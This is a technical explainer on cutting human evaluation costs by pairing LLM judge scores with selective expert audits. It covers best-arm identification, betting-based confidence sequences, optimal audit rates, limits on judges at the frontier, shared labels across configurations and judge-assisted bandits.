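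The second task used human preferences between answers on MT-Bench. The six arms were older models, including GPT-4, Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the algorithm had to find GPT-4, which had the highest average human preference score. It succeeded in 32% of 40 runs, compared with 17% for a random guess. Accuracy rose from 20% at a 5% audit rate to 45% at a 50% rate. These percentages are rough because each rate had only ten runs. Ten runs also can't produce a figure of 45% unless some runs counted as half right.

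None of the MT-Bench runs met the stopping rule within their 200 steps. Ao and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias and the small differences between the best models. The small differences seem more important, because the correction removes the bias on average. At a 5% audit rate, the expert provides about ten labels per run, fewer than two per model, which is too few to estimate six biases accurately. For a task like this, a team would do better to accept any arm within a small tolerance of the best, as Ao and colleagues did in their later MT-Bench experiment.

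The third task combined routing with ticket classification. Each of the six configurations had a prompt, a model and a rule for the order in which to handle tickets. Half of the score was for classification accuracy, 30% for meeting the response deadline and 20% for avoiding unnecessary escalation to a person. The response times were simulated.

| Configurations | Average score |
|---|---|
| Urgent tickets first, GPT-5 nano (two prompts) | 0.890 |
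| First come, first served, GPT-5 nano (two prompts) | about 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with urgent tickets first or with routing based on deadlines | about 0.833 |

The first two configurations are tied, so Ao and colleagues count a run as successful if it picks either of them. The share of successful runs, which they call "design-class accuracy", was 75% with about 6% of evaluations audited, 80% with 11%, 81% with 20% and 85% with 50%, over 100 runs at each audit rate. The algorithm picked a DeepSeek configuration in only 3 of the 400 runs, so the difficult choice was between the two routing rules for GPT-5 nano, where guessing would succeed half the time.

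Eight times as many audits raised accuracy by ten percentage points, though with 100 runs per rate, some of this difference could be chance. The judge needed little correction here because its prompt contained the correct priority, the response time and whether the ticket went to a person, which together make up nearly all of the score. The main difficulty was the small gap of 0.015 between the top two groups. Distinguishing them with the published intervals would take more than 40 million replies per arm.

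The average run lasted the full 500 steps at every audit rate, so the accuracy figures measure how often the leader after 500 evaluations was a good choice, not how often the stopping rule was right. The same may be true of the ticket task, because its runs made about as many model calls (roughly 600 each) as the MT-Bench runs, which all reached their limit. This evidence is weak because the two tasks may have needed different numbers of calls per step.

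### Narrower intervals from betting

The imaginary gambler can also provide much narrower intervals. To test whether an arm's mean could be some value $\mu$, a gambler with 1 unit of wealth bets against it. If $\mu$ is the true mean, the bets are fair and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching 20 is good evidence that $\mu$ is wrong. The confidence sequence consists of every $\mu$ against which the gambler hasn't reached 20.

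Suppose an expert marks replies as successes or failures, and the team wants to test whether the success rate is 0.5. The gambler's wealth grows by half after each success and falls by half after each failure. If the rate is 0.5, the expected change in wealth is zero. If 16 of the first 20 replies are successes, the wealth is $1.5^{16} \times 0.5^4$, or about 41, and the team can reject 0.5.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* applies this idea to audited judge scores in a method called AAELI. Here the gambler bets on a corrected score for each reply, which averages to the true mean however inaccurate the judges are. After $n$ replies, the wealth from one size of bet $\beta$ is

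$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(1 + \beta\, S_t(\mu)\right)$$

where $S_t(\mu)$ is now a rescaled difference between the corrected score and $\mu$. Since nobody knows the best bet size in advance, the method averages the wealth over many sizes.

The audit floor limits the bets, because a gambler who could lose everything on one heavily weighted audit would be unable to continue. But it no longer sets the width of the interval directly. If a candidate value is wrong by a small amount $\Delta$, then in large samples

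$$2\log(\text{wealth}) \approx \frac{n\Delta^2}{V}$$

where $V$ is the actual variance of the corrected score. PP-LUCB's intervals allow for a variance of 100 when the floor is 0.1, even if the true figure is close to 1. A betting interval adapts to the true figure without anyone having to know it beforehand. In the example with a gap of 0.1, this would probably reduce the requirement from a million replies per arm to several thousand.

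AAELI uses the empirical likelihood in its name to help choose its bets. For each reply, it records the weighted human score and terms that compare the judges' scores on audited replies with their scores on all replies. These comparison terms average zero, so the method can add any multiple of them to the human scores to cancel noise. Empirical likelihood is a standard statistical technique for combining the scores and comparison terms. For each candidate mean, it involves finding weights on the observations that make the human scores average to that candidate and the comparison terms average to exactly zero. If the weights have to be very unequal, the candidate is implausible.

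Redoing this calculation at every check would not give a valid confidence sequence, because the combination would depend on the same scores used in the test. AAELI instead learns the best combination from earlier replies and uses it to bet on the next reply. The paper's main theorem shows that, in large samples, this preserves nearly all the evidence in the full calculation. The confidence sequence stays valid even while the learned combination is still poor.

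The researchers tested the method on simulated data with three judges, 10,000 items and a target audit rate of 20%, repeating the experiment 500 times. The table shows the average number of human labels each method needed to narrow a 95% confidence sequence to a total width of 0.10.

| Method | Human labels |
|---|---|
| AAELI | 620 |
| Active statistical inference | 734 |
| A more robust version of it | 781 |
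| Prediction-powered inference with uniform audits | 880 |
| A method that learns the audit rule under a budget | 1,121 |

All five kept their coverage above 95%. AAELI's advantage over active statistical inference grew from 16% at this width to 24% at a width of 0.06.

Most of AAELI's advantage over uniform prediction-powered inference seems to come from how it builds its intervals. When every method audited uniformly, AAELI needed 36% fewer labels than prediction-powered inference to reach an interval width of 0.07. At a width of 0.06, its learned audit rule needed about 10% fewer labels than uniform auditing. Auditing where the judges disagreed did worse than auditing uniformly.

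Zrnic and Candès had already described a simpler method, which bets on ordinary corrected scores and may do almost as well as AAELI. The two methods performed about equally when given the same accurate predictions and uniform audits, but AAELI did better when the researchers deliberately distorted the predictions. A team that keeps its predictions well calibrated, for example by regularly refitting the line from judge scores to human scores, could probably use the simpler method.

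AAELI estimates one average and does not choose between arms, but a team could run it separately for each arm and keep PP-LUCB's leader, challenger and stopping rule. Splitting a 5% error probability across four arms would give each arm 1.25%, so the gambler would need a wealth of 80 to reject a value. The short correctness proof would still apply, since it requires only that all the intervals contain their arms' true averages at the same time. The experiments on single averages do not show how many labels this would save when choosing an arm.

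### Stopping when the budget runs out

A team with a fixed number of expert hours may not need a confidence sequence. It can spend the whole budget and then choose the arm with the best estimate. Because the team checks the estimates only once, ordinary intervals are valid, and they are narrower. In the AAELI simulation, the confidence sequence after all 10,000 items ran from 0.472 to 0.526, a width of 0.054. An ordinary 95% interval from the same method at the same audit rate had a width of 0.034. Since precision improves with the square root of the number of labels, a team that gave up the option of stopping early could match the confidence sequence's width here with about 60% fewer expert labels.

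The team can estimate beforehand whether its budget is likely to be enough. In the earlier example, configurations A and B have a true gap of 0.04. With 10,000 judged replies and 300 audits for each, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.019, so A would come out ahead about 98% of the time. With 75 audits each, the standard error would rise to about 0.035, and A would come out ahead about 87% of the time. To make these calculations, the team has to guess the gap and the size of the residuals, which it can do from a small pilot.

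The team can also plan a few checks in advance. If it plans five and uses a 99% interval at each, the chance that any of the five intervals is wrong is at most 5%. For approximately normal estimates, a 99% interval is about 31% wider than a 95% interval, whereas a confidence sequence can be twice as wide. Planned checks suit an expert who returns grades in weekly batches. At each check, the team could drop configurations that are clearly worse and use the remaining audits on the others, as long as its intervals account for every comparison it might act on.

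Confidence sequences are more useful when the team has no idea how large the gap is. A few dozen audits may reveal that one configuration is much worse than another, and a team with a fixed budget would waste the rest. If two configurations are almost equally good, the team won't be able to run enough audits to tell them apart, so it should also decide beforehand how small a difference it is willing to ignore. It can then stop once the confidence intervals show that the leader is within that distance of the best arm, even if the intervals still overlap.

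## How much human evaluation can a judge save?

A judge lets a team buy fewer human scores, but the team has to pay for the judge calls and score more replies to reach the same precision. Suppose it audits a constant share $p$ of one arm's replies and predicts the human score with the best straight line through the judge scores. Each scored reply then costs $c_F + p\,c_Y$, and the number of replies needed is proportional to the variance per scored reply from the earlier formula. Multiplying the two gives the cost of matching the precision of one human score:

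$$(c_F + p\,c_Y)\left(r^2 + \frac{1-r^2}{p}\right)$$

where $r$ is the judge-human correlation. When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on the audit rate. The term $c_F(1-r^2)/p$ falls as the team audits more, and $c_Y\,r^2 p$ rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, so the best constant rate is

$$p^* = \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\frac{c_F}{c_Y}}$$

and the cost at that rate is

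$$\left(r\sqrt{c_F} + \sqrt{c_Y(1-r^2)}\right)^2$$

If a judge call takes 1 unit and an audit takes 20, this is $(r + \sqrt{20(1-r^2)})^2$, compared with 20 for a human score alone.

| Correlation | Best audit rate | Human scores needed, compared with no judge | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 85% | 19.1 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 62% | 15.2 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 28% | 8.1 | 59% |

If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with human scores, a team that would have spent $200 on 1,000 human scores can spend $81 by having the judge score about 2,560 replies and humans score about 280 of those. At a correlation of 0.5, the team saves about $9, which is hardly worth the effort of setting up the judge. Below 0.43, using the judge costs more than it saves.

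The audit rate matters most when the judge is mediocre. Auditing 10% of replies is almost ideal at a correlation of 0.9, but at 0.5 it raises the cost to 23.3, 16% more than using no judge. A team that copies a low audit rate from another experiment could therefore spend more than it would without a judge.

Making judge calls cheaper can raise the saving only to $r^2$, the saving if the judge were free. That limit is 25%, 49% and 81% for correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. When an expert costs 500 times as much as a judge call, the savings are already close to it, at 21%, 44% and 77%.

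These figures leave out the cost of producing the replies, which is reasonable for a live service that produces them anyway. But in an offline test, the judge's method needs more replies than human scoring does. If each reply costs 5 units to generate, the saving at a correlation of 0.9 drops from 59% to 31%, and at 0.7 it drops to 4%.

The same judge can also save much more on one arm than on another. In the earlier example, the judge that passes 10% of configuration A's failures and 40% of B's has a correlation of 0.94 on A and 0.73 on B. It would save 69% of the cost of measuring A but only 28% for B.

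### A lower bound with the same form

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues ask how cheaply any algorithm could find the best arm. They give an example in which the judge scores and residuals are roughly normal and independent of each other. An algorithm with an error probability of at most $\delta$ must then expect to pay at least

$$\sum_{k \neq k^*} \frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\Delta_k^2}\left(\sqrt{c_F}\,\sigma_{F,k} + \sqrt{c_Y}\,\sigma_{R,k}\right)^2$$

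where $k^*$ is the best arm, $\Delta_k$ is the gap of arm $k$, and $\sigma_{F,k}$ and $\sigma_{R,k}$ are the standard deviations of its judge scores and residuals. The underlying theorem concerns the limit of very small $\delta$.

Under that independence assumption, the judge score accounts for a share $r^2$ of the variance of the human scores, and the residual accounts for the rest. The squared bracket then equals the cost formula above multiplied by the variance of the human scores. In this model the residuals have the same variance for every reply, so auditing some replies more than others has no benefit.

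With a gap of 0.1, $\delta$ = 5%, human scores with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.9, the bound is about 780 units for each inferior arm. With human scores alone, it is about 1,920. The real cost will be higher in both cases because the sum leaves out the cost of evaluating the best arm.

Ao and colleagues describe PP-LUCB, their algorithm from the previous section, as near-optimal because its cost bound grows with $1/\Delta_k^2$ and $\log(1/\delta)$ in the same way. But its bound has $(1/4 + 1/p^2)(c_F + c_Y\rho)$ in place of the squared bracket, where $p$ is now the audit floor and $\rho$ is the average audit rate. With both at 10%, that factor is about 300, while the squared bracket in this example is about 1.3.

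### When the judge is no better than the system it grades

A high correlation is especially hard to reach when the tested system is very good. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human scores needed.

They prove that, for scores of 0 or 1 in the setting of prediction-powered inference, no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance than that method with the best weight on the judge. Even with unlimited free judge scores, each human score is therefore worth at most $1/(1-r^2)$ human scores without a judge, where $r$ is the correlation between judge and human scores. They also prove that if the judge agrees with the human score at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then $r^2$ is at most 1/2, so each human score is worth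 at most two without a judge.

If the expert passes 90% of a configuration's replies, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time but provides no information. Any judge with 90% agreement makes as many errors as the configuration has failures. At best, all of these errors are good replies that it wrongly fails, so it catches every failure but half of its warnings are false alarms. Its $r^2$ is then 0.44, and each human score is worth 1.8 scores without the judge. If the judge's agreement rate equals the configuration's success rate, this best-case figure approaches two as both approach 100%.

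The financial saving is smaller than the saving in human evaluations because the judge also costs money. If $r^2$ is 1/2 and the prices are 1 for a judge evaluation and 20 for a human one, the cost formula gives 15.0, which is 25% less than using human evaluations alone.

The limit applies even when the judge and the expert agree often. If a configuration succeeds on 99% of requests and the judge marks a random 1% of its replies as failures, the judge and the expert agree about 98% of the time. The judge's average is exactly right, but its scores have zero correlation with the expert's, so it saves no human evaluation. The team can't rely on the average because it would need human scores to know that it is correct.

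Without human scores, a judge can reverse the ranking of models more accurate than itself. Suppose the judge's answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key and are right 80% of the time, and every model tested is right wherever the judge is. A model with 90% accuracy matches the judge on that 80% and on the 10% where both are wrong, so it scores 90%. A model with 95% accuracy scores only 85%, because it is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the judge.

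Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. On MMLU, the value of a human score stayed below two except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it approached two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the value slightly exceeded two for a model five percentage points less accurate, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. They report that earlier studies of prediction-powered evaluation rarely raised the effective number of human scores by more than 50%.

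The models are old now, but the theorem applies to any model for which checking an answer is about as hard as producing one. Checking is often easier, particularly when the judge has information that the system lacked, such as a refund policy or the customer's order history. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general version in which the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model. The limit is then $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge with half as many mistakes could make each human score worth up to four. For configuration B, the judge errs on 9.6% of replies and the configuration fails on 24%, which gives a limit of 5. The actual value is only 2.1, so even a judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model may save much less than the theorem permits.

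The result also assumes that the team picks outputs for human scoring uniformly at random. Sampling more heavily where the judge is unreliable can do better, though Dorner and colleagues found that dividing the test items into groups rarely gained more than a factor of two at the frontier. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives policies for choosing which inputs get the expensive rating. How much these policies help depends on the cheap rater's overall error, the variance of the expensive ratings, and how much the cheap rater's errors vary from case to case.

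*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. A team that already has trustworthy limits on those rates might save more human evaluation, because Dorner and colleagues' setting excludes that information. A team that has to learn the rates from the same human labels doesn't have this advantage.

### One label for several arms

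These limits all apply to measuring one arm at a time. A team comparing several configurations can save more if one human label scores all of them. For example, a bank's chatbot may have to recognise what a customer wants before it can reply. Once a person has labelled a request as reporting a lost card, the team can check every configuration's answer against that label.

Sharing labels also removes much of the random variation that comes from giving the configurations different requests. Suppose both configurations are right on 73% of requests, only A is right on 7%, only B is right on 3%, and both are wrong on the rest. Their accuracies are 80% and 76%. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.02, the team would need about 1,710 labels if the configurations answered separate requests. It would need about 250 if they answered the same requests, a saving of 86% without using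 a judge.

A label can be shared only if it describes the case rather than a particular output. Ao and colleagues give intent, priority and outcome category as examples. An expert's grade for the tone of a reply applies only to that reply, and a preference between two answers applies only to that pair.

Sharing also changes which judge errors matter. If the judge scores two arms' replies to the same request 0.2 too low, the errors cancel in the comparison. Ao and colleagues therefore set the audit probability in proportion to the root mean squared difference between the two arms' residuals, so as to estimate the difference between the arms precisely. A request gets few audits if the judge's error is about the same for both arms, even if that error is large.

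### The joint allocation program

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues work out the cheapest way to combine shared labels with selective buying. The algorithm first chooses a bundle, a set of configurations to run on the next request. It decides whether to buy the label only after seeing the request, the outputs and the judge scores, which together form the pre-audit state.

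The method needs a finite list of candidate models, each of which specifies the probability of every judge score and human score. One of them must be true, but the algorithm does not know which. For instance, configuration A might succeed on 60% of requests and B on 57% under one candidate, while B succeeds on 64% under another. The algorithm only has to rule out the alternatives, which are the candidates whose best configuration differs from the true model's.

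Let $q_B$ be the amount of sampling for bundle $B$, and let $x_{Bg}$ be that amount multiplied by the probability of buying the label in state $g$. The program minimises the expected cost

$$\sum_B \sum_g \mu_B(g)\left[c^F_B\,q_B + c_Y\,x_{Bg}\right]$$

where $\mu_B(g)$ is the probability of state $g$ and $c^F_B$ is the cost of running the bundle and judging its outputs. For every alternative $a$, the plan must satisfy

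$$\sum_B d^a_B\,q_B + \sum_B\sum_g \mu_B(g)\,h^a_{Bg}\,x_{Bg} \ \ge\ 1$$

Here $d^a_B$ is the average evidence against alternative $a$ from the pre-audit state, and $h^a_{Bg}$ is the average extra evidence from the label. Both are Kullback-Leibler divergences, which measure the expected increase from an observation in the log-likelihood of the true model relative to the alternative. The last constraint, $p\,q_B \le x_{Bg} \le q_B$, keeps the probability of buying a label between the audit floor $p$ and 1.

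Ao and colleagues prove that any algorithm with an error probability of at most $\delta$ has an expected cost of at least the program's minimum multiplied by a factor that depends only on $\delta$. The factor is 2.65 at $\delta$ = 5% and grows roughly like $\log(1/\delta)$ as $\delta$ shrinks.

The rule for buying a label comes from the program's dual, which assigns a price $\eta_a$ to evidence against each alternative. This price is how much the minimum cost would rise if the program required one more unit of that evidence. A label in state $g$ is therefore worth

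$$H_{Bg} = \sum_a \eta_a\,h^a_{Bg}$$

If this value exceeds the label's price, the algorithm always buys the label. If it is lower, the algorithm buys only as often as the audit floor requires. If they are equal, the evidence constraints determine the probability of buying. Neyman allocation, by contrast, raises the audit rate gradually with the size of the judge's errors.

### Why sharing and waiting can each lower the cost

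Ao and colleagues prove with two small constructions that both features can be strictly useful. The first, about sharing, has two configurations that succeed on 60% and 40% of requests, independently of each other, and a judge whose scores carry no information. In one alternative, the first configuration's rate is only 20%, and in the other, the second configuration's rate is 80%. A label for one output provides evidence $h$ (about 0.38) against one alternative and none against the other.

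If each label scores only one output, the algorithm needs $1/h$ labelled outputs from each configuration, at a total cost of $2(c_F + c_Y)/h$. If a shared label scores both outputs, each label provides evidence against both alternatives, and the total cost is $(2c_F + c_Y)/h$. With $c_F = 1$ and $c_Y = 20$, sharing labels cuts the cost by 48%, from about 110 to 58. The saving approaches 50% as labels get more expensive.

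The second construction is about waiting to see the judge's score or other information before deciding whether to request a human label. The algorithm always runs both configurations, and each request falls into one of two equally likely states. A human label provides 10 units of evidence against only the first alternative in state 1, and 1 unit against only the second alternative in state 2. The state itself provides no evidence for or against any model.

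The cheapest plan runs $q = 2$ bundles, always buys the label in state 2, and buys it 10% of the time in state 1. It costs $2c_B + 1.1c_Y$, where $c_B$ is the cost of one bundle and $c_Y$ is the cost of one label. An algorithm that must fix a single purchase probability in advance has to buy every label to collect enough evidence in state 2, so it costs at least $2c_B + 2c_Y$. If a bundle costs 2 units and a label costs 20, waiting to see the state before deciding whether to buy the label saves 41%.

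This plan collects most of its labels where each one provides less evidence. Labels in state 1 are so informative that a few are enough, and more of them would not help rule out the second alternative. The example is deliberately extreme. For a label to provide 10 units of evidence, a 60% success rate has to fall almost to zero under the alternative. In a milder example from the same paper, letting the audit probability depend on the state saves only about 4%.

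### The finite-model experiment

Ao and colleagues also build an algorithm from the program. At each step, it finds the candidate model that best fits the data so far and follows the allocation that would be cheapest if that model were true, with some extra exploration. It stops when every model that still fits well enough has the same best configuration. The algorithm's expected cost approaches the lower bound as the permitted error goes to zero.

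The test used three configurations with true success rates of 0.60, 0.57 and 0.54. It also included two alternative models, one in which the second rate was 0.64 and one in which the third was 0.62. Running a configuration cost 1 unit, a human label cost 10, and the permitted error was 5%. The judge's scores had the same distribution under all three models, so they could not identify the best configuration, but they came with a state that indicated how informative a human label would be.

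The table shows average costs over 1,000 runs. In the correlated case, configurations tended to succeed and fail on the same requests, as real ones probably do when some requests are harder than others.

| Method | Independent outcomes | Correlated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint allocation | 4,585 | 2,287 |
| One configuration per request | 5,145 | 5,176 |
| Purchase probability fixed before seeing the state | 5,312 | 2,517 |
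| All three configurations on every request | 4,316 | 2,245 |

Joint allocation cost 11% less than testing one configuration per request when outcomes were independent and 56% less when they were correlated. Waiting to see the state reduced the cost by 14% and 9%, respectively. All four methods kept their errors below 5%.

The simplest way of sharing labels, which runs all three configurations on every request and still chooses labels by state, was nevertheless the cheapest. It cost 6% less than the full program with independent outcomes, but with correlated outcomes the difference was within chance. The program's allocation is optimal only once the algorithm has identified the true model, and at a 5% error level this takes much of the run. The program became cheaper than the simple method only when Ao and colleagues required a much smaller error probability. Even at one error in a billion,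 the program cost 19% more than the theoretical limit.

Sharing matters more when there are more configurations. In a test with 32 configurations, where a label cost 200 times as much as a run, joint allocation cost about 4,000 units, while testing one configuration per request cost 16,000. With 128 configurations, the costs were about 7,900 and 61,000, and 5% of the one-at-a-time runs had not finished. Running every configuration on every request was again slightly cheaper than the full program.

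Requiring the true model to be on the list is a serious weakness. In one of the correlated settings, Ao and colleagues shifted the success probabilities within each state by 0.025 without changing any configuration's overall success rate. The algorithm then chose wrongly in 433 of 1,000 runs. A support team is unlikely to know its success rates that accurately before the test, so it should not rely on this stopping rule.

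They also tested a safer method that needs no list and buys a label for every request. For each pair of configurations, an imaginary gambler bets that the first is better, and the algorithm drops the second if the gambler's wealth reaches $(K-1)/\delta$ times its starting value, where $K$ is the number of configurations. With three configurations and $\delta$ = 5%, the threshold is 40 times the starting wealth. This method made one error in 90,000 runs over a wide range of settings. Its average cost was about 221,000 units, which is not directly comparable with the costs in the main experiment because many of these settings had smaller gaps.

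### BANKING77

The most striking saving came from a test on BANKING77, a public set of real online-banking questions, each labelled with one of 77 intents. Ao and colleagues had four configurations predict the intents of 385 questions, five per intent. Each configuration paired one of two models, Fable 5.1 or Astra, with one of two prompts. One prompt asked for the intent directly, and the other asked the model to distinguish between similar intents. The configurations' accuracies ranged from 86.0% to 94.8%.

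The goal was to find a configuration within one percentage point of the best on these 385 questions, with an error probability of at most 5%. Each output cost 0.01 units and each label cost 1, so generating all 1,540 outputs cost 15.4 units. The table gives averages over 400 runs.

| How the algorithm chose questions to label | Labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from all questions | 222.1 | 237.5 |
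| Only where the configurations disagreed | 27.7 | 43.1 |
| Adaptively, among the disagreements | 24.0 | 39.4 |

All four configurations gave the same answer to 338 of the 385 questions. A label on one of those questions would show that all four were right or all four were wrong, so it cannot affect the comparison. Restricting the labels to the other 47 questions lowered the total cost by 82%, and choosing adaptively among them lowered it by a further 9%.

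Very little of this saving comes from a judge. The adaptive method saved 198 labels compared with uniform sampling, and 194 of those came from skipping unanimous questions, which a program can find by comparing the answers. The experiment had no separate LLM judge. Its automatic scores were the configurations' own confidence ratings, which helped only to group the remaining questions. Even if the ratings produced all of the adaptive step's saving, that would be fewer than four labels per run.

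A smaller test on 77 other questions gave a similar result. Uniform sampling needed an average of 49.8 labels, sampling from disagreements needed 6.4, and adaptive sampling needed 5.0. On another set of 77 questions, the algorithm needed no labels to find a configuration within five percentage points of the best, because the configurations disagreed too rarely to differ by more than that.

The guarantee covers only the questions in the test set. The best two configurations differ by 3.4 percentage points on those 385 questions, but as an estimate of the difference on future customers' questions, that figure could have a standard error of up to 1.8 points. To reduce this error, the team would need to run the configurations on new questions rather than collect more labels on the same ones. This takes little labeling when the team has to label only the disagreements.

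The method also depends on answers that a program can recognise as identical. Five chatbots will almost never write the same reply to a complaint, so hardly any request would get unanimous replies. An expert could instead write the correct resolution once per complaint and let an LLM judge compare every reply with it, but the judge's errors would affect the scores again, and the team would still need to audit some individual replies.

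## How does a judge help when reward is earned while learning?

A team with live customers wants low regret. Ji and colleagues study the case in which the algorithm sees the true reward on every pull and the judge only adds information. Their algorithm is called Machine Learning-Assisted Upper Confidence Bound (MLA-UCB).

MLA-UCB has no rule for when to ask a human. It needs the true reward for every reply, so the expert would still have to read them all, and the team would also pay for the judge. The method is therefore better suited to rewards that are recorded automatically, such as sales or clicks, than to expert grades.

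### Correcting for lucky draws

MLA-UCB uses the line described earlier, which predicts the human score from the judge score. If $\hat\beta$ is its slope for an arm with $n$ live replies and a pool of $N$ archived replies that only the judge has scored, the corrected mean is

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y - \frac{N}{n+N}\,\hat\beta\,\left(\bar F_{\text{live}} - \bar F_{\text{pool}}\right)$$

Suppose the expert's scores for a configuration's first 100 live replies average 0.70. The judge's scores average 0.80 on the same replies and 0.76 on the configuration's pool of 10,000 replies, so the live requests were probably easier than usual. With a slope of 0.5, the algorithm lowers its estimate by half the 0.04 difference between the judge's averages, from 0.70 to 0.68.

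As with any fitted line, the judge's average bias has no effect, however large. If the judge scored every reply 0.3 lower, the two judge averages would be 0.50 and 0.46, and the difference would still be 0.04. Even a judge that gives its highest scores to the worst replies is useful, because the slope becomes negative. The algorithm never compares one arm's judge average with another's, so it doesn't matter which arms the judge favours.

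The pool is essential, though. Without it, the only judge average comes from the live replies themselves, so there is no difference to correct for, and the weight $N/(n+N)$ is zero because $N$ is zero. Even if the judge scored every live reply accurately, there would be no way to tell whether those replies were typical.

### The two-part confidence bound

Two independent errors remain in the corrected mean. The first comes from the average judge score over all $n+N$ replies, which still contains some luck. The second comes from the part of the human score that the judge can't predict, and only more human scores can reduce it. MLA-UCB adds an allowance for each:

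$$\hat\mu + q_t\left(\sqrt{\frac{\hat s^2}{n+N}} + \sqrt{\frac{Z\,\hat s_\varepsilon^2}{n}}\right)$$

Here $\hat s^2$ is the estimated variance of the human scores and $\hat s_\varepsilon^2$ is their estimated variance around the fitted line. $Z$ is a factor slightly above 1 that allows for error in the slope. The multiplier $q_t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, with error probability $1/(2t\sqrt{\log t})$ in round $t$. The t-distribution accounts for the variances being estimated.

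The full algorithm is short.

1. It tries every arm four times, which is enough to estimate the variances and the slope.
2. It fits each arm's line and computes the corrected mean.
3. It adds the two allowances to get each arm's upper bound.
4. It serves the next customer with the arm that has the highest upper bound, records both scores and returns to step 2.

Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.9, and an arm has 100 live replies and a pool of 10,000. The bracket is then about 0.010 + 0.044 = 0.054, compared with 0.10 for human scores alone, so the algorithm can rule out a bad arm with far fewer customers.

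With no pool, the bracket would be 0.144, which is worse than ignoring the judge, because the first allowance uses the full variance of the human scores even though the judge accounts for part of it. Ji and colleagues could not find an estimate of the smaller variance with the independence their proof requires. If small-sample effects are ignored, the pool must be about twice the size of the live sample to improve the bound at a correlation of 0.9, 11 times at 0.7 and 55 times at 0.5.

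The live sample that matters here is the one from the worse arms, which the algorithm tries only occasionally. An overly wide bound on the best arm does little harm, since it makes the algorithm choose that arm more often. But the team doesn't know which arm is best, so it needs a pool for every arm.

### How much regret the judge can save

The regret guarantee rests on three assumptions. Each arm's human and judge scores must follow a joint normal distribution, the pool must grow at least as fast as $(\log T)^{4/3}$, and the pool's judge scores must have the same distribution as the live ones. If $\Delta_k$ is the gap of arm $k$, $s_k$ the standard deviation of its human scores and $r_k$ its judge-human correlation, the expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most

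$$\sum_{k\neq k^*} \frac{2\Delta_k \log T}{\log\left(1+\dfrac{\Delta_k^2}{s_k^2(1-r_k^2)}\right)} + O\left((\log T)^{5/6}\right)$$

The judge affects the result only through the factor $1-r_k^2$, as if it had multiplied the variance of the human scores by that factor. The table shows the first term for one inferior arm with a gap of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Correlation | Coefficient of log T | Regret over 10,000 rounds | Customers sent to the worse arm |
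|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 94 | 470 |
| 0.7 | 5.3 | 49 | 244 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 19 | 96 |

These figures leave out the remainder, which may be large. At 10,000 rounds, $\log T$ is 9.2 and $(\log T)^{5/6}$ is 6.4, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant multiplying the second term. The table is therefore better evidence of how regret changes with the correlation than of how large the regret is.

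Ji and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Even with an unlimited pool, no algorithm can have a smaller first term if its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$ on all problems of this kind. This condition excludes tricks such as always choosing arm 1.

The proof imagines a second world in which the worse arm's human scores are high enough to make it the best, while its judge scores have exactly the same distribution as before. The pool looks the same in both worlds, so the algorithm has to try the arm on customers to find out which world it is in. Each try gives, on average,

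$$\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{\Delta_k^2}{s_k^2(1-r_k^2)}\right)$$

units of evidence, and the algorithm needs about $\log T$ units in total. In the example, one customer provides 0.020 units without a judge and 0.096 with a correlation of 0.9.

A judge that ranks two configurations wrongly can still help a bandit learn which is better, depending on how a team uses its scores. Take the judge that wrongly ranked configuration B above A. A bandit that took its score as the reward would lose about 400 successful conversations over 10,000 customers. An ordinary bandit with human scores would lose about 84, going by the first term of the bound. MLA-UCB would lose about 40, or roughly half as many, because the judge's correlation with the expert on B is 0.73. These figures are rough because the scores in that example are 0 or 1, not normally distributed.

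It is less clear how large the pool has to be in practice. For 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.2, the first term in the explicit version of the theorem falls below that of an ordinary algorithm only with about 35,000 judge scores per arm at a correlation of 0.9, or about 135,000 at 0.7. The simulations suggest that much smaller pools are enough.

The assumption that the distributions match deserves more of a team's attention. Suppose the archived requests are harder than today's, so that the judge's average in the pool is 0.05 too low. With a slope of 0.8, the corrected mean will be about 0.04 too low while the pool is much larger than the live sample. If every arm has the same shift and a similar slope, the errors roughly cancel when arms are compared. If not, an error of 0.04 is enough to make A and B look equally good. Ji and colleagues note that the assumption becomes less plausible as the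 pool grows, because a larger pool usually reaches further into the past. Replacing the judge with a newer model would cause the same problem unless the team also re-scored the pool.

### Batches for other distributions

Judge and human scores are often whole numbers or pass/fail results, which are far from normally distributed. Ji and colleagues therefore give a second version of MLA-UCB that applies the chosen arm to a batch of $m$ customers each round. The average score of a large batch is close to normally distributed even when individual scores are not.

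The estimate stays the same, but $\sqrt{2\log t}$ replaces the multiplier from the t-distribution. The algorithm also multiplies the whole allowance by $1+m^{-1/3}$, a 22% increase for batches of 100. The algorithm does not need to know the range or variance of the scores. The first term of the regret bound again shrinks in proportion to $1-r_k^2$.

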